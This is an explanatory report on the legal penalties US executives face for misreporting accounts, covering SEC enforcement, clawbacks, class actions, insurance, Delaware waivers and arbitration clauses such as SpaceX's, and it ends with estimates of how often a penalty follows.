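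A no-fault clawback gives honest executives a reason to check the figures, because they will lose money if someone else's error inflates their bonus. It adds little deterrence for dishonest executives, who risk only having to return the excess. It may also encourage executives to argue that an error is too small to need a restatement. According to the 2022 adopting release in the Federal Register, the SEC considered applying the rule only to large restatements but decided to include small ones. Peirce, an SEC commissioner, supported the idea of a clawback but voted against this version, calling it expansive, inflexible and impractical in *Erroneous Clawbacking* (2022).

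The SEC reopened the subject of executive pay in 2025. Mayer Brown's *SEC Sends Three Rulemaking Proposals for OIRA Review* (2026) lists clawbacks among the requirements that participants in a June 2025 roundtable identified for possible reconsideration. The proposal that followed on November 13, 2026 deals with disclosure and includes a new provision on how companies report their clawbacks. The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) does not list Rule 10D-1 among the rules to amend, so companies would still have to recover the money.

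An SEC proposal might leave investors knowing less about which executives owe their companies excess pay. Companies currently have to disclose when a "named executive officer" has owed excess pay for 180 days or more. That group usually has at least five members, and the proposal would cut it to the CEO and CFO, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026). If the disclosure duty continues to follow that definition, the head of a division could owe the company money without investors learning his or her name. The SEC is still taking comments, and the existing rules remain in effect.

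### What three executives faced at Archer-Daniels-Midland

David Woodcock, who became the SEC's enforcement director in May 2026, has cited the case against Archer-Daniels-Midland (ADM) as an example of how he wants to handle false accounts. ADM, which processes crops and trades commodities, had told investors that its Nutrition business would raise operating profit by 15 to 20 per cent a year. According to the SEC (2026), when Nutrition fell short of its targets in 2021 and 2022, executives moved profit to it from other parts of the company.

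They allegedly did this by changing the prices at which ADM's businesses traded with one another. Nutrition received retroactive rebates and price changes that outside customers would not normally get. Such transfers don't change a company's total profit, but investors had valued Nutrition as the part that would grow. ADM had also told them its businesses traded with one another at prices "approximating market".

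In January 2026 the SEC settled with ADM and two former executives and sued a third. ADM paid a $40 million penalty. Vince Macciocchi, the former head of ADM's Nutrition business, returned $404,343 in gains and interest and paid a $125,000 penalty. Ray Young, the CFO until 2022, returned $575,610 and paid a $75,000 penalty, according to Fortune (2026). RTTNews' *SEC Fines ADM $40 Million In Accounting Fraud Case* adds that Macciocchi accepted a three-year officer-and-director bar.

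These sums are modest for senior executives of companies as large as ADM, who commonly earn several million dollars a year. Someone on $3 million would earn the amount of Young's penalty in nine days and Macciocchi's in fifteen. The SEC regarded the rest of what they paid as money that was never rightfully theirs. If those repayments equalled their whole gain, an executive weighing only the money would be deterred by Young's terms only if the chance of punishment exceeded 88 per cent, and by Macciocchi's only if it exceeded 76 per cent. This calculation leaves out the bar, legal costs and lost reputation, which may well have hurt more.

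Vikram Luthar, who was CFO of Nutrition and then of ADM, is fighting the case and has more at stake. The SEC accuses him of directing the transfers and charges him with fraud, false certification and failing to return pay under Section 304. It wants an injunction, a bar, a civil penalty and the return of his gains. The agency alleges he sold more than $1.8 million of ADM stock at inflated prices, according to Securities Docket's *SEC Charges Archer-Daniels-Midland and Three Former Execs with Accounting Fraud* (2026). His lawyer says the transfers were long-standing, transparent practices that the company approved in good faith.

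Neither clawback applies to Macciocchi's pay from the years in dispute. Section 304 covers only CEOs and CFOs, and he was neither at ADM. Rule 10D-1 would cover someone in his position, but only for pay received from October 2023 onwards.

ADM's penalty was 200 times as large as those of Macciocchi and Young combined, despite Atkins's objections to fining companies. It might have been larger if the SEC had not given ADM credit for cooperating, according to the NYU SEED (2026) entry on the case. ADM neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and said the Justice Department had closed its own investigation, according to Bloomberg Government's *ADM to Pay $40 Million to Settle SEC Accounting Fraud Probe* (2026).

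Settlement terms have since become less damaging to a defendant's reputation. In May 2026 the SEC rescinded a 1972 policy that stopped people who settled from publicly denying the allegations, and said it would not enforce promises not to deny them in existing settlements. An executive can now settle and still tell future employers that the allegations were wrong.

### How many cases the SEC brings

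The SEC filed 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026, which ended on September 30. Of these, 235 were new cases, or standalone actions, and the other 113 were follow-on proceedings to ban or suspend people after a conviction, injunction or similar order. Two-thirds of the standalone actions charged at least one individual, according to the SEC (2026). WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) gives the same proportion for fiscal 2025, when the total was much higher.

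These figures cover the whole securities industry, and cases about fraudulent offerings and investment advisers made up much of the total. The database that Randall draws on is a better guide to enforcement against executives of public companies. Cornerstone Research and New York University use it to track actions against public companies and their subsidiaries. It includes far fewer cases, and the number has fallen much faster.

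| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All SEC enforcement actions | 456 | 348 |
| Standalone actions | 303 | 235 |
| Standalone actions charging an individual (calculated from the two-thirds share) | About 202 | About 157 |
| Actions against public companies and subsidiaries | 56 | 16 |
| Those involving company reporting and disclosure (calculated from shares of 39 and 50 per cent) | About 22 | 8 |

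The 16 actions were the fewest since the database began in fiscal 2010, and less than half the previous low of 37. But the share that named individuals was higher than in any of the previous ten years, which fits the SEC's promise to focus on the people responsible.

Executives who misreport can face a lower risk of charges even when the SEC charges executives in a larger share of its cases, because it may be bringing fewer cases. If 100 companies misreport each year and the SEC brings cases against 50 of them, charging executives in 40 per cent of those cases, executives at 20 companies face charges. If it then brings only 15 cases but charges executives in 80 per cent of them, executives at 12 companies face charges, and the chance that a misreporting company's executives will be charged falls from 20 per cent to 12 per cent.

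The SEC charged individuals in about 45 fewer standalone actions in fiscal 2026 than in the previous year, a drop of 22 per cent. The number of public-company actions naming individuals probably fell too. There were only 16 public-company actions in total, down from 56, so the number naming individuals must have fallen unless fewer than three in ten of the 2025 actions named anyone. The database of public-company actions may miss suits against an executive alone, but the SEC's own total includes them and also fell.

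Part of the decline matters less because the SEC stopped bringing technical cases that no dishonest CFO worried about. But actions over company reporting and disclosure, the category closest to misreporting, also fell, from about 22 to eight. Settlements also became lighter. Only 63 per cent of settling defendants in the public-company cases had to pay anything, compared with an average of 92 per cent from 2017 to 2025, and none admitted guilt.

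### The case for fewer cases

The SEC's leaders reject the number of enforcement actions as a measure of success. Atkins argues that rewarding staff only for bringing actions discourages them from dropping weak ones. The agency's published totals leave out the 1,095 matters it closed without action in fiscal 2025. When the SEC (2026) published its fiscal 2025 results, it criticised its previous leaders for bringing 95 cases since fiscal 2022 over firms' failure to keep employees' messages. Those cases led to $2.3 billion in penalties, but the agency could identify no direct harm to investors. It added that fraud cases often take two years or more to produce results, and that the previous leaders had rushed out many cases before the change of president in January 2025.

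The fall in new SEC cases may be partly temporary. The SEC was changing enforcement directors at the time, which probably slowed its work. Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) found that the pace of new cases picked up during the first half of 2026, with June filings about 25 per cent above May's.

Other decisions are harder to explain by timing. In 2017 the SEC sued Guy Elliott, a former CFO of the mining company Rio Tinto, over the value of coal assets. It dropped its remaining claims against him in January 2026, less than a year after a judge ruled that they could go to trial. In February it dropped a 2023 case against another former CFO. The SEC may have had good reasons to drop each case, and Elliott had already spent more than eight years defending himself. But an executive who sees the agency drop such cases may reasonably conclude that fighting a case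 is worthwhile.

The SEC's most concrete attempt to raise the chance of detection is the Financial Reporting and Accounting Unit, which it created on August 5, 2026. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cleary Gottlieb Discusses SEC's Financial Reporting and Accounting Unit Within Enforcement Division* (2026), the unit will bring lawyers and accountants together and free them from other kinds of cases. Its head, Timothy Zimmerman, was previously general counsel of an audit firm. Accounting cases are slow because investigators have to reconstruct accounting judgements from large volumes of records, so a permanent specialist staff could help substantially. WilmerHale also expects a new SEC office for artificial intelligence and data analysis to find anomalies earlier. The SEC created the accounting unit less than two months before the fiscal year ended, too late to affect that year's figures.

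### Companies that paid while no individual did

Critics doubt that the SEC will pursue powerful executives, with or without a new unit. Schiffrin points to three settlements from the last weeks of 2024 in which large companies paid a total of $232 million and the SEC charged no individuals.

UPS paid $45 million for overvaluing an asset. It told investors in a quarterly report that nothing had happened to require a new valuation, although several weeks earlier it had signed a preliminary agreement to sell the asset for far less than its stated value. The eventual write-off cut the company's net income by 20 per cent.

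Becton Dickinson, which makes medical equipment, paid $175 million. The Food and Drug Administration had told it to stop selling one of its most important products until it got new approval. The company told investors only that it was pausing shipments to make upgrades, and published forecasts that assumed sales would soon resume. It also left out recall costs, which overstated one quarter's operating income by 82 per cent.

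The energy company Entergy paid $12 million for failing to check properly whether its growing stock of spare materials was still worth its recorded value, even after a consultant identified at least $177 million of potential surplus.

All three settlements came before Atkins took over as chairman, so they are evidence of a long-standing habit rather than his policy. Schiffrin cites an older analysis of SEC cases from 2005 to 2007 that also found individuals at big firms fared better than those at small ones. His fear about Atkins rests partly on Atkins's statement that it is sometimes "too hard—or just not appropriate—to pin the blame on individuals", for example when they lacked the full picture or received bad legal advice.

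That caveat could apply to at least one of Schiffrin's examples. Becton's senior managers agreed on the plan to resume sales after consulting lawyers and other experts, which would make scienter difficult to prove. Entergy's case concerned poor accounting procedures, and the SEC did not need to show that anyone had lied. UPS looks harder to excuse because it had its own low estimate and then a preliminary sale agreement. Still, a company's settlement does not establish what any particular executive knew.

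The SEC does not have to prove fraud to charge an individual. In April 2026 it settled with Key Tronic, a manufacturer, over false inventory entries and poor controls, and with two executives for allegedly causing the violations. One of them was the company's CFO at the time of the conduct and its CEO when the SEC announced the settlement.

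## Who pays when shareholders sue

Executives rarely pay when shareholders sue over false accounts. The company and its insurers fund almost all of the typical settlement, even when the complaint accuses the CEO and CFO of fraud. This weakens the deterrent effect of the most common type of legal action. Investors filed 121 securities class actions in the first half of 2026, according to Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026). The SEC brought 16 actions against public companies in its entire 2026 fiscal year.

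### From a fall in the share price to a lawsuit

A case usually begins when a company corrects its accounts, or reveals some other bad news, and its share price falls. Law firms that specialise in these suits look for investors who bought at the earlier price, then sue on behalf of everyone who bought between the first allegedly false statement and the correction. An investor who lost $5,000 could not afford to sue alone, but thousands of investors together may have a claim worth hundreds of millions. Their lawyers take a share of the recovery and get nothing if they lose. In American courts, the loser does not normally pay the winner's legal costs. *Mapping the American Shareholder Litigation Experience* (Cox and Thomas, 2010) lists this rule among the features that encourage class actions.

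Most of these suits rely on Rule 10b-5, which the SEC issued under section 10(b). To win, investors must prove six things:

1. The defendant made a materially false or misleading statement.
2. The defendant acted with scienter.
3. The deception was connected with the purchase or sale of a security.
4. The investors relied on the statement.
5. They lost money.
6. The deception caused the loss.

Reliance would be impossible to prove for a large class if each member had to show that he or she had read the accounts. Since 1988 the Supreme Court has allowed courts to presume it. In an efficient market the share price reflects the company's public statements, so investors who rely on the price indirectly rely on those statements. Investors must also show that the misstatement caused their loss, which is why lawyers wait for the price to fall before suing. The Court ruled in 2005 that paying an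 inflated price is not enough, because an investor who resells before the truth emerges may lose nothing. Investors therefore have no practical remedy for a lie that is never exposed.

The typical share price fall behind shareholder suits has grown every year since 2022 and reached 23 per cent in early 2026, the largest in 14 years. Filings also rose above the 93 made in the second half of 2025. Fifteen of the new cases concerned AI, and those cases accounted for 73 per cent of the market value that the sued companies lost when their class periods ended.

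### What investors must show before they see any documents

In 1995 many members of Congress believed that lawyers were suing after almost any large fall in a company's share price and then searching the company's files for evidence. Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act over President Clinton's veto. The Act stops plaintiffs from demanding internal documents until the judge has ruled on the defendants' motion to dismiss. To survive that motion, the complaint must set out specific facts that create a "strong inference" of scienter.

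Appeals courts disagreed about what this meant, and a strict 1999 ruling in the Silicon Graphics case later gave researchers a natural experiment. The Supreme Court settled the main question in 2007, ruling that a case can proceed only if the judge considers guilt at least as likely as any innocent explanation. For example, it suggests guilt if a CFO sold most of his stock a week before a restatement, but the sale suggests very little if he sold the same number of shares every quarter. Appeals courts have also held that a signed Section 302 certificate does not by itself create the required inference of guilt, since otherwise every accounting error would support a fraud claim against the people who signed.

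Cox and Thomas report that judges dismissed about 20 per cent of cases before the Act and about 40 per cent of those from 1998 to 2003. The consulting firm NERA observed a slight decline in dismissals in the first half of 2026, according to Cooley's *Securities Class Action Trends* (2026).

The additional dismissals probably include some good cases as well as weak ones. The best proof of what an executive knew is usually in the company's emails, which investors cannot demand at this stage. They have to rely on public records, former employees and any government investigation. The rule therefore protects honest executives but also gives some protection to those who hide fraud well.

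The Act also tried to give investors more control over their lawyers. Small shareholders have too little at stake to supervise a case, so lawyers used to run cases largely as they wished. Class members can now apply to lead the case, and the court presumes that the applicant with the largest loss is the best choice. This favours pension funds and other institutions, which served as lead or co-lead plaintiff in 61 per cent of the Rule 10b-5 cases that settled in the first half of 2026.

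### Why surviving cases settle

Once a judge refuses to dismiss a case, the company must hand over its documents and let the plaintiffs' lawyers question its executives under oath. It also faces a large claim. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Settlements* (2026) estimates investors' potential losses using methods that plaintiffs' lawyers use, and puts the median at $660 million for the Rule 10b-5 cases that settled in early 2026. A company with a one-in-ten chance of losing such a case at trial would lose $66 million on average, plus its legal costs. Those cases settled for a median of about $23 million.

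Plaintiffs' lawyers have their own reasons to settle. They have paid the expenses of the case themselves, and another two years of work might add little to their fee. Cox and Thomas warn that these lawyers may bring weak suits and settle strong ones for too little. Both sides usually prefer a settlement to a jury's verdict, and trials are very rare.

Companies settled 39 class actions, including the few without a Rule 10b-5 claim, for a total of $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026. The median settlement was $20 million, compared with an inflation-adjusted $13 million for 2017 to 2025. The largest was $740 million.

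Critics say companies pay these settlements whether or not anyone did wrong. One early study claimed to show this, but it used only six companies, and Cox and Thomas note that no large study has supported it. In Cornerstone Research's data, settlements tend to be larger when a company has reported deliberate misstatements or prosecutors have brought criminal charges. But the best predictor of a settlement's size is the amount investors might have lost, which is a poor measure of any executive's guilt. Many of the suits do not concern accounts at all. Among the 36 Rule 10b-5 settlements in early 2026, only 13 involved alleged breaches of accounting rules and only three followed a restatement.

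### How little individuals contribute

Individual directors and executives pay only about 0.4 per cent of settlements on average, according to Hopkins (2012), in *Private Enforcement of Securities Laws and Financial Reporting Choices*. At that rate, individuals would contribute $80,000 to a $20 million settlement, which several defendants might split. Hopkins gives no source or method for the figure, so it is safer to treat it as a rough indication. An average can also hide a few large payments among many cases in which individuals pay nothing.

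Gary Winnick, the founder of the telecommunications company Global Crossing, made one of the largest such payments. He contributed $55 million to a settlement after selling more than $730 million of stock before the company went bankrupt in 2002. The settlement did not establish that he had committed fraud, and the stock would have been worth something even with accurate accounts. But suppose misleading statements accounted for a tenth of an executive's $730 million in stock sales. The executive would gain $73 million, so even a certain payment of $55 million would not be a deterrent.

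Executives and directors are most likely to pay personally when the company is bankrupt and its insurance cannot cover the claim, or when a lead plaintiff insists on it. Both conditions were present at WorldCom, where twelve former directors paid nearly $25 million of their own money in 2005 because New York State's pension fund, the lead plaintiff, would not settle with them otherwise. Most plaintiffs' lawyers have no reason to insist, because insurance or company funds offer an assured payment and executives resist much harder when the money is their own.

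### Indemnification and insurance

An executive's first protection is the company's promise of indemnification. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the law lets a company pay an executive's legal costs, settlements and judgments in suits by outsiders if the executive acted in good faith and reasonably believed that the conduct served the company. If the case settles, no court has decided whether the executive met this standard, so the company decides, through directors who are not defendants, independent lawyers or a shareholder vote. The company can also pay the executive's legal costs as the case proceeds, provided the executive promises to repay the money if he or she turns out not to qualify.

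Delaware is stricter about derivative suits, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf. Such suits accompanied 61 per cent of the Rule 10b-5 settlements in early 2026. Any damages go to the company, so if it indemnified the executive for them, it would be paying itself. Delaware therefore generally allows it to cover only the executive's legal costs.

Directors' and officers' insurance fills this gap and several others. A standard policy has three parts, which the trade calls sides:

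- Side A pays executives directly when the company cannot indemnify them, for example because it is bankrupt or because the money would settle a derivative suit.
- Side B repays the company for what it has spent on indemnifying executives.
- Side C covers the company's own liability in securities cases.

A large company rarely buys all its cover from one insurer. It might buy $10 million from one insurer, another $10 million from a second that pays once the first $10 million is used up, and so on up to $100 million or more. Companies often add a top layer of Side A cover that only individuals can use, so that the company's own claims cannot exhaust it.

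Directors' and officers' insurance policies exclude deliberate fraud and illegal profits, but the exclusion typically applies only after a court has found that the fraud occurred and the executive can no longer appeal. A settlement produces no such finding, so the insurer pays. The executive therefore has a strong reason to settle before trial, and so do the plaintiffs, who might lose the insurance money if a court finds fraud. Delaware's Supreme Court has also rejected the argument that insuring fraud is against public policy, in a 2021 case about a food company's coverage.

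Insurance and indemnification are much less useful against the government.

| Cost to the executive | Can the company pay it? | Can insurance pay it? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal defence | Usually, though the executive may have to repay it | Usually, until a final finding of fraud |
| Settlement of a class action | Usually | Usually |
| Settlement of a derivative suit | Generally not in Delaware | Usually |
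| SEC civil penalty | Not under the SEC's standard settlement terms | Not under those terms |
| Pay recovered under Section 304 | No, as a federal appeals court in New York ruled in 2010 | Generally not, apart from legal costs |
| Excess pay recovered under Rule 10D-1 | No | Only under a policy that the executive pays for |
| Prison or an officer-and-director bar | No | No |

A $75,000 SEC penalty can therefore cost a CFO more than a $20 million class action settlement in which the CFO was a defendant.

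### When shareholders pay shareholders

When executives do not pay, much of the money comes from shareholders, who are then partly funding their own compensation. This is known as the circularity objection. Suppose a pension fund owns 5 per cent of a company and holds 5 per cent of the claims against it. The company pays the full settlement of $20 million, and the plaintiffs' lawyers take a quarter of it. The fund bears $1 million of the cost as an owner and receives $750,000 as a member of the class, so it loses $250,000, before counting its share of the company's legal fees.

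Insurance spreads the cost of settlements, but shareholders still bear it because their companies pay the premiums. An investor with stakes in hundreds of companies pays a little towards every settlement and receives a little from some of them. Over many years the payments and receipts should roughly cancel out, apart from what the lawyers and insurers keep.

The objection is weaker for investors who are not diversified. Someone who put her savings into one company near the peak has a real loss, and a settlement moves money to her from people who had owned the stock all along. But she will not recover much, since the median settlement in early 2026 was 5.4 per cent of investors' estimated losses. That is little compensation from an expensive process, so class actions must be justified mainly as a deterrent.

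Insurers could deter misreporting by charging more to companies whose managers seem likely to misreport. The law professors Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed underwriters, brokers and others in the trade to find out whether insurers do this. In *Predicting Corporate Governance Risk* (2007), they reported that insurers do try to price each company's risk, and that underwriters pay attention to the firm's culture and its managers' character. A company whose board tolerates an aggressive CEO should therefore pay more.

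Higher insurance premiums probably do not deter the CEO. If a company's premium rises by $1 million because its CEO takes risks with the accounts, a CEO who owns 1 per cent of the stock bears $10,000 of the increase. The insurer also sets the premium before it can know about any fraud in the coming year. Baker and Griffith found in *The Missing Monitor* (2007) that insurers did little to supervise companies after selling the policy. Cox and Thomas report from the same work that insurers do not control the defence of a claim either. The company chooses the lawyers and presses the insurer to settle within the policy's limits, earlier and for more than the insurer would like. Higher premiums may still influence a board when it chooses a CEO or designs a bonus plan, which is also when Spindler expects corporate fines to work.

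Shareholder suits may still deter executives, who suffer in ways insurance cannot cover. They spend days answering questions under oath, their emails may become public, and other companies may hesitate to hire them. It is hard to say how much these harms matter, because Karpoff and colleagues' evidence on job losses comes from government cases, and a class action alone is probably less damaging. If the judge dismisses the suit, the executive may never have to produce a document. Hopkins nevertheless found that reporting worsened after the Silicon Graphics ruling made such suits harder to win, which suggests that the threat has some effect even though individuals pay so little.

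### Delaware's waiver for careless officers

Exculpation removes a liability altogether, whereas indemnification and insurance only change who pays it. Delaware introduced it for directors in 1986. The year before, the state's Supreme Court had held the directors of Trans Union liable for approving the sale of the company too hastily, and insurance for directors was becoming scarce. The legislature let companies use their charters to free directors from damages for breaching the duty of care, the duty to act with reasonable diligence.

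Officers had no such protection until August 2022, when Delaware extended the option to the CEO, the CFO, the controller and other senior officers. Plaintiffs' lawyers had begun naming officers in suits over mergers, partly because judges were dismissing the claims against directors. The officers' waiver does not cover disloyalty, bad faith, intentional misconduct, knowing violations of law or improper personal benefits. It also does not cover suits by the company or derivative suits, an exception that applies only to officers.

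Because of these limits, the waiver does little to help an executive who publishes false accounts. It covers only duties under Delaware law, so it does not affect federal fraud claims. The Securities Exchange Act separately voids any provision that waives compliance with its rules. An officer whose careless accounting harms the company can also still be held liable, because that claim belongs to the company. The waiver mainly helps when shareholders sue directly over carelessness, for example over a misleading document that asked them to approve a merger.

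Law firms expected companies to adopt the waiver quickly. To test this, Frankenreiter and Talley (2026), in *Sticky Charters*, used a language model to read 5,651 charters and amendments, and researchers checked samples and corrected errors. By July 31, 2024, only 459 (21 per cent) of the 2,150 companies with liability waivers had extended them to officers. Within a year of the 1986 reform, more than 90 per cent of a sample of Delaware companies had protected their directors.

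The cost of amending a charter does not seem to explain the difference. Companies that went public after the reform could have included the waiver from the start, but slightly more than half left it out. Investors did not seem alarmed by the waiver, since share prices barely moved when companies proposed it. Frankenreiter and Talley think that companies may be waiting to see how courts and shareholders respond, or that the waiver may not matter much because officers have other protection. The second explanation fits misreporting well, because an executive who already has indemnification and insurance gains little from a waiver that does not cover fraud.

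### Arbitration instead of class actions

A more important change would be to stop shareholders from suing as a group. A company could do this by requiring each investor to take any claim to a private arbitrator. For decades the SEC's staff discouraged companies from imposing this requirement by refusing to speed up the registration of their new shares. A company needs the faster registration if it wants to choose the day it goes public. The refusals were a practice rather than a formal policy, according to Carlton Fields' *SEC Rearranges Score for Declaring Registrations Effective*.

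On September 17, 2025, the SEC reversed its policy on clauses that require shareholders to arbitrate their claims. Under *Acceleration of Effectiveness of Registration Statements* (2025), staff reviewing such a clause now consider only whether the company has disclosed it adequately. The SEC reasoned that the Federal Arbitration Act favours arbitration agreements and that nothing in the securities laws clearly overrides it. It also said that the ban on waiving compliance with the securities laws does not guarantee investors the right to sue in court or bring a class action. It took no position on whether any particular clause is enforceable.

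Delaware may not allow mandatory arbitration clauses. Under a state law that took effect in August 2025, a company can restrict where shareholders bring certain claims only if it leaves them at least one court in the state. Atkins and many commentators think this rules out mandatory arbitration. Gavril and Tsui (2026), in *Delaware Law Permits Companies to Adopt Mandatory Arbitration Clauses*, disagree. They argue that the law covers people suing "in their capacity as stockholders", whereas investors can bring a federal fraud claim after selling all their shares. They also argue that federal arbitration law would override a state ban in any case. Both work in a law firm's securities litigation practice, and no court has yet confirmed their reading.

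#### How SpaceX's bylaws work

Texas has no such restriction, and the first companies to adopt these clauses are incorporated there. Zion Oil & Gas, a small exploration company, did so in December 2025. SpaceX followed when it went public in June 2026 and raised $75 billion. Its bylaws cover most disputes between shareholders and the company, its directors, its officers and Elon Musk. Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer* (2026) explains that they work in stages:

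1. Shareholders must first take their claim to the Texas Business Court, a state court.
2. If a court finally rules that the claim does not belong there, it goes to binding arbitration.
3. If arbitration is unavailable, the claim goes to the federal court in Houston or, if that court has no jurisdiction, to a local state court.

The first stage sends claims to the Texas Business Court, but that court cannot hear Rule 10b-5 claims because federal law gives federal courts exclusive power over claims under the Securities Exchange Act. Rule 10b-5 claims therefore go to arbitration, while claims under the Securities Act of 1933 over the share offering stay in the Texas court. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* calls this division intentional. The bylaws also forbid class actions in every forum and waive the right to a jury.

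The ban on class actions may matter more than the arbitration clause. Courts have often enforced such bans in arbitration agreements, but there is very little law on whether a company can ban class actions in court. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* are certain that someone will challenge the arrangement, and they warn that the company could face an impractical number of separate arbitrations.

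#### The effect on deterrence

Supporters argue that arbitration would cut legal fees and end settlements that companies agree to only because they fear a jury. Gavril and Tsui say companies could then contest claims on their merits. Many weak suits would disappear, and if the circularity objection is right, diversified shareholders would save money.

Many strong suits would disappear too. An investor with a $5,000 loss will not hire an accounting expert to arbitrate a claim, so only large institutions could afford to bring one. Natalia Renta writes in *Why the SEC Should Reverse Course on Shareholder Arbitration Clauses* (Chief Investment Officer) that class actions have recovered about $100 billion for investors in 30 years. Arbitration is also usually private. If executives fear embarrassment and public questioning most in these suits, that privacy would remove much of the remaining deterrent,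 even though the executives' own payments would hardly change.

Arbitration clauses do not stop the SEC or prosecutors from acting against the same executives. But the SEC is bringing far fewer cases against public companies, so if private suits also declined, more misreporting would go without a legal response.

Few companies have followed SpaceX so far. Renta counted more than 330 initial public offerings in the year after the SEC's decision, and only SpaceX's included an arbitration clause. She takes this as a sign that companies think the clauses are bad for business. Legal uncertainty is at least as plausible a reason, particularly for companies incorporated in Delaware.

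The law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock expect arbitration clauses to spread. In their view, companies can already send most derivative claims to arbitration by contract. Sending class actions there is harder because it probably requires a provision in the charter or bylaws, which current law makes either invalid or uncertain. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Kahan & Rock on Delaware's Newest Dilemma* (2026), they predict that some states will change their laws to attract companies that want arbitration. Delaware would then risk losing incorporation fees and legal business. They propose that Delaware permit the clauses, but only in a company's charter, which a board cannot change without a shareholder vote. Shareholders in an established company would then have to agree before they lost the right to sue together.

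## How large a penalty an executive should expect

An executive faces a legal penalty for misreporting only if someone discovers the false figures, the SEC or prosecutors open a case, they name the executive as well as the company, and the case ends in a sanction. The chance of a penalty is the product of the chances of these four steps, so it can be small even if no single step is unlikely. If each step has a 50 per cent chance, the overall chance is about 6 per cent.

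Executives whose misreporting is discovered also lose money, and often their jobs, before any authority acts. A realistic estimate of the penalty they face has to count those losses separately from the legal penalties.

### How much fraud nobody discovers

Researchers cannot count undiscovered frauds directly. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to estimate their number. Andersen audited Enron and about a fifth of all large public companies. When Enron's false accounts were exposed in late 2001, Andersen's other clients came under suspicion and soon had to find new auditors. The new auditors, journalists and investors betting on falling share prices all had strong reasons to look for fraud at these companies.

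The study covered companies with more than $750 million in assets: 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 others. It counted frauds that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. The method assumes that fraud had been equally common in both groups, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of it at Andersen's former clients. On those assumptions,

share of fraud normally discovered = exposure rate at other companies ÷ exposure rate at former Andersen clients

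If fraud surfaced at 9 per cent of Andersen's former clients and 3 per cent of other companies, for example, two frauds in three would normally go undetected. The best estimate from the actual data is that 33 per cent of fraud comes to light, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 24 to 45 per cent. That estimate implies that about 10 per cent of large public companies are committing securities fraud in an average year, although "fraud" here includes unproven allegations.

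The assumption that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies is fairly well supported. From 1998 to 2000, its clients scored no worse than other companies on any of eight measures of fraud or suspicious accounting. Dyck and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the special scrutiny had faded, and found no statistically significant difference. The assumption that scrutiny exposed all fraud at Andersen's former clients is surely too strong, and any fraud it missed would put the true discovery rate below a third.

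The normal discovery rate could instead be underestimated. A new auditor may insist on corrections that the old one would have treated as matters of judgement, partly to avoid blame for a predecessor's work, and this would overstate misreporting among Andersen's clients. The figures are also more than twenty years old, and Sarbanes-Oxley's controls may have improved discovery since.

### From discovery to a sanction

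The SEC pursues only a fraction of the misreporting that comes to light. From 2001 to 2014 it issued an average of 54 accounting enforcement releases a year, while investors filed an average of 220 securities class actions, or about one release for every four suits. In fiscal 2026 the SEC brought only eight actions over company reporting. Investors were filing about 240 class actions a year, and if 36 per cent of those concerned accounting, as in recent settlements, there was roughly one SEC action for every eleven accounting suits. Both ratios are crude, since many suits are weak and several releases can concern one case, but 10 to 25 per cent is a reasonable range for the chance that discovered misreporting leads to an SEC case.

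When the SEC does act, it usually names at least one executive. In *Does financial reporting misconduct pay off even when discovered?*, a Columbia Business School working paper, Amiram, Huang and Rajgopal (2018) identified 1,548 SEC releases since 2003 that alleged both fraud and reporting or bookkeeping violations. Of these, 1,069 (69 per cent) named at least one executive. Any particular executive is less likely to be named, because the SEC may name a colleague instead.

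Most of those cases had ended in a judgment or settlement by the time of the study. But more than a third of defendants who settled in recent public-company cases paid nothing, and the SEC sometimes drops a case.

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Someone discovers the misreporting | 24% | 45% |
| The SEC opens a case | 10% | 25% |
| The SEC names the executive | 50% | 70% |
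| A sanction follows | 60% | 90% |
| All four steps | 0.7% | 7% |

The last two ranges involve more guesswork than the first. The result also averages over misreporting of every size, and a CFO who invents billions of dollars in assets runs a much higher risk at every step than one who stretches an estimate.

### Criminal charges, prison and pardons

*The Consequences to Managers for Financial Misrepresentation*, which covers 788 enforcement actions from 1978 to 2006, found that 28 per cent of the individuals whom the authorities held responsible faced criminal charges and penalties. Prison sentences averaged 4.3 years, which is severe but far below the statutory maximums.

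The fines are much less frightening. In *Negation of Sanctions*, Fulmer, Knill and Yu (2023) studied executives who faced SEC fraud cases resolved between 1996 and 2014. The median executive paid $100,000, including any profits handed back, while annual pay in the sample averaged $3.2 million. On average, the SEC filed its case 3.4 years after the fraud ended and resolved it 1.4 years later.

In a more recent working paper, Dain Donelson, Justin Hopkins and Andrea Tillet examined more than 7,000 allegations of white-collar crime that federal agencies had referred to the Justice Department. According to UVA Darden, the business school where Hopkins teaches, executives were 23 per cent less likely to face prosecution than other people accused of similar crimes. Those whom prosecutors charged were 12 per cent more likely to go to prison, and their sentences were nearly eight months longer.

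The two effects roughly cancel out, so executives and other suspects had about the same expected punishment. The researchers think prosecutors avoid charging executives unless the evidence is very strong, because these cases take almost a year longer and are twice as likely to go to trial. If certainty deters more than severity, a low chance of a harsh punishment deters executives less than a higher chance of a milder one would. But the referrals cover many kinds of white-collar crime, and the study compares executives only with other suspects, so it does not show whether the expected punishment is large enough to deter misreporting.

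Prison is less certain after a conviction than it once was. In October 2022 a federal jury convicted Trevor Milton, the founder of the electric-truck company Nikola, of fraud for misleading investors about its products and technology. A judge sentenced him to four years in prison, but he remained free while he appealed, and President Trump pardoned him in March 2025 before he had served any time. The pardon also ended prosecutors' attempt to make him repay investors. That same week, Trump commuted the sentence of Carlos Watson, whom a jury had convicted of deceiving investors and lenders about the finances of his company, Ozy Media. Watson had been due to start a prison term of almost ten years.

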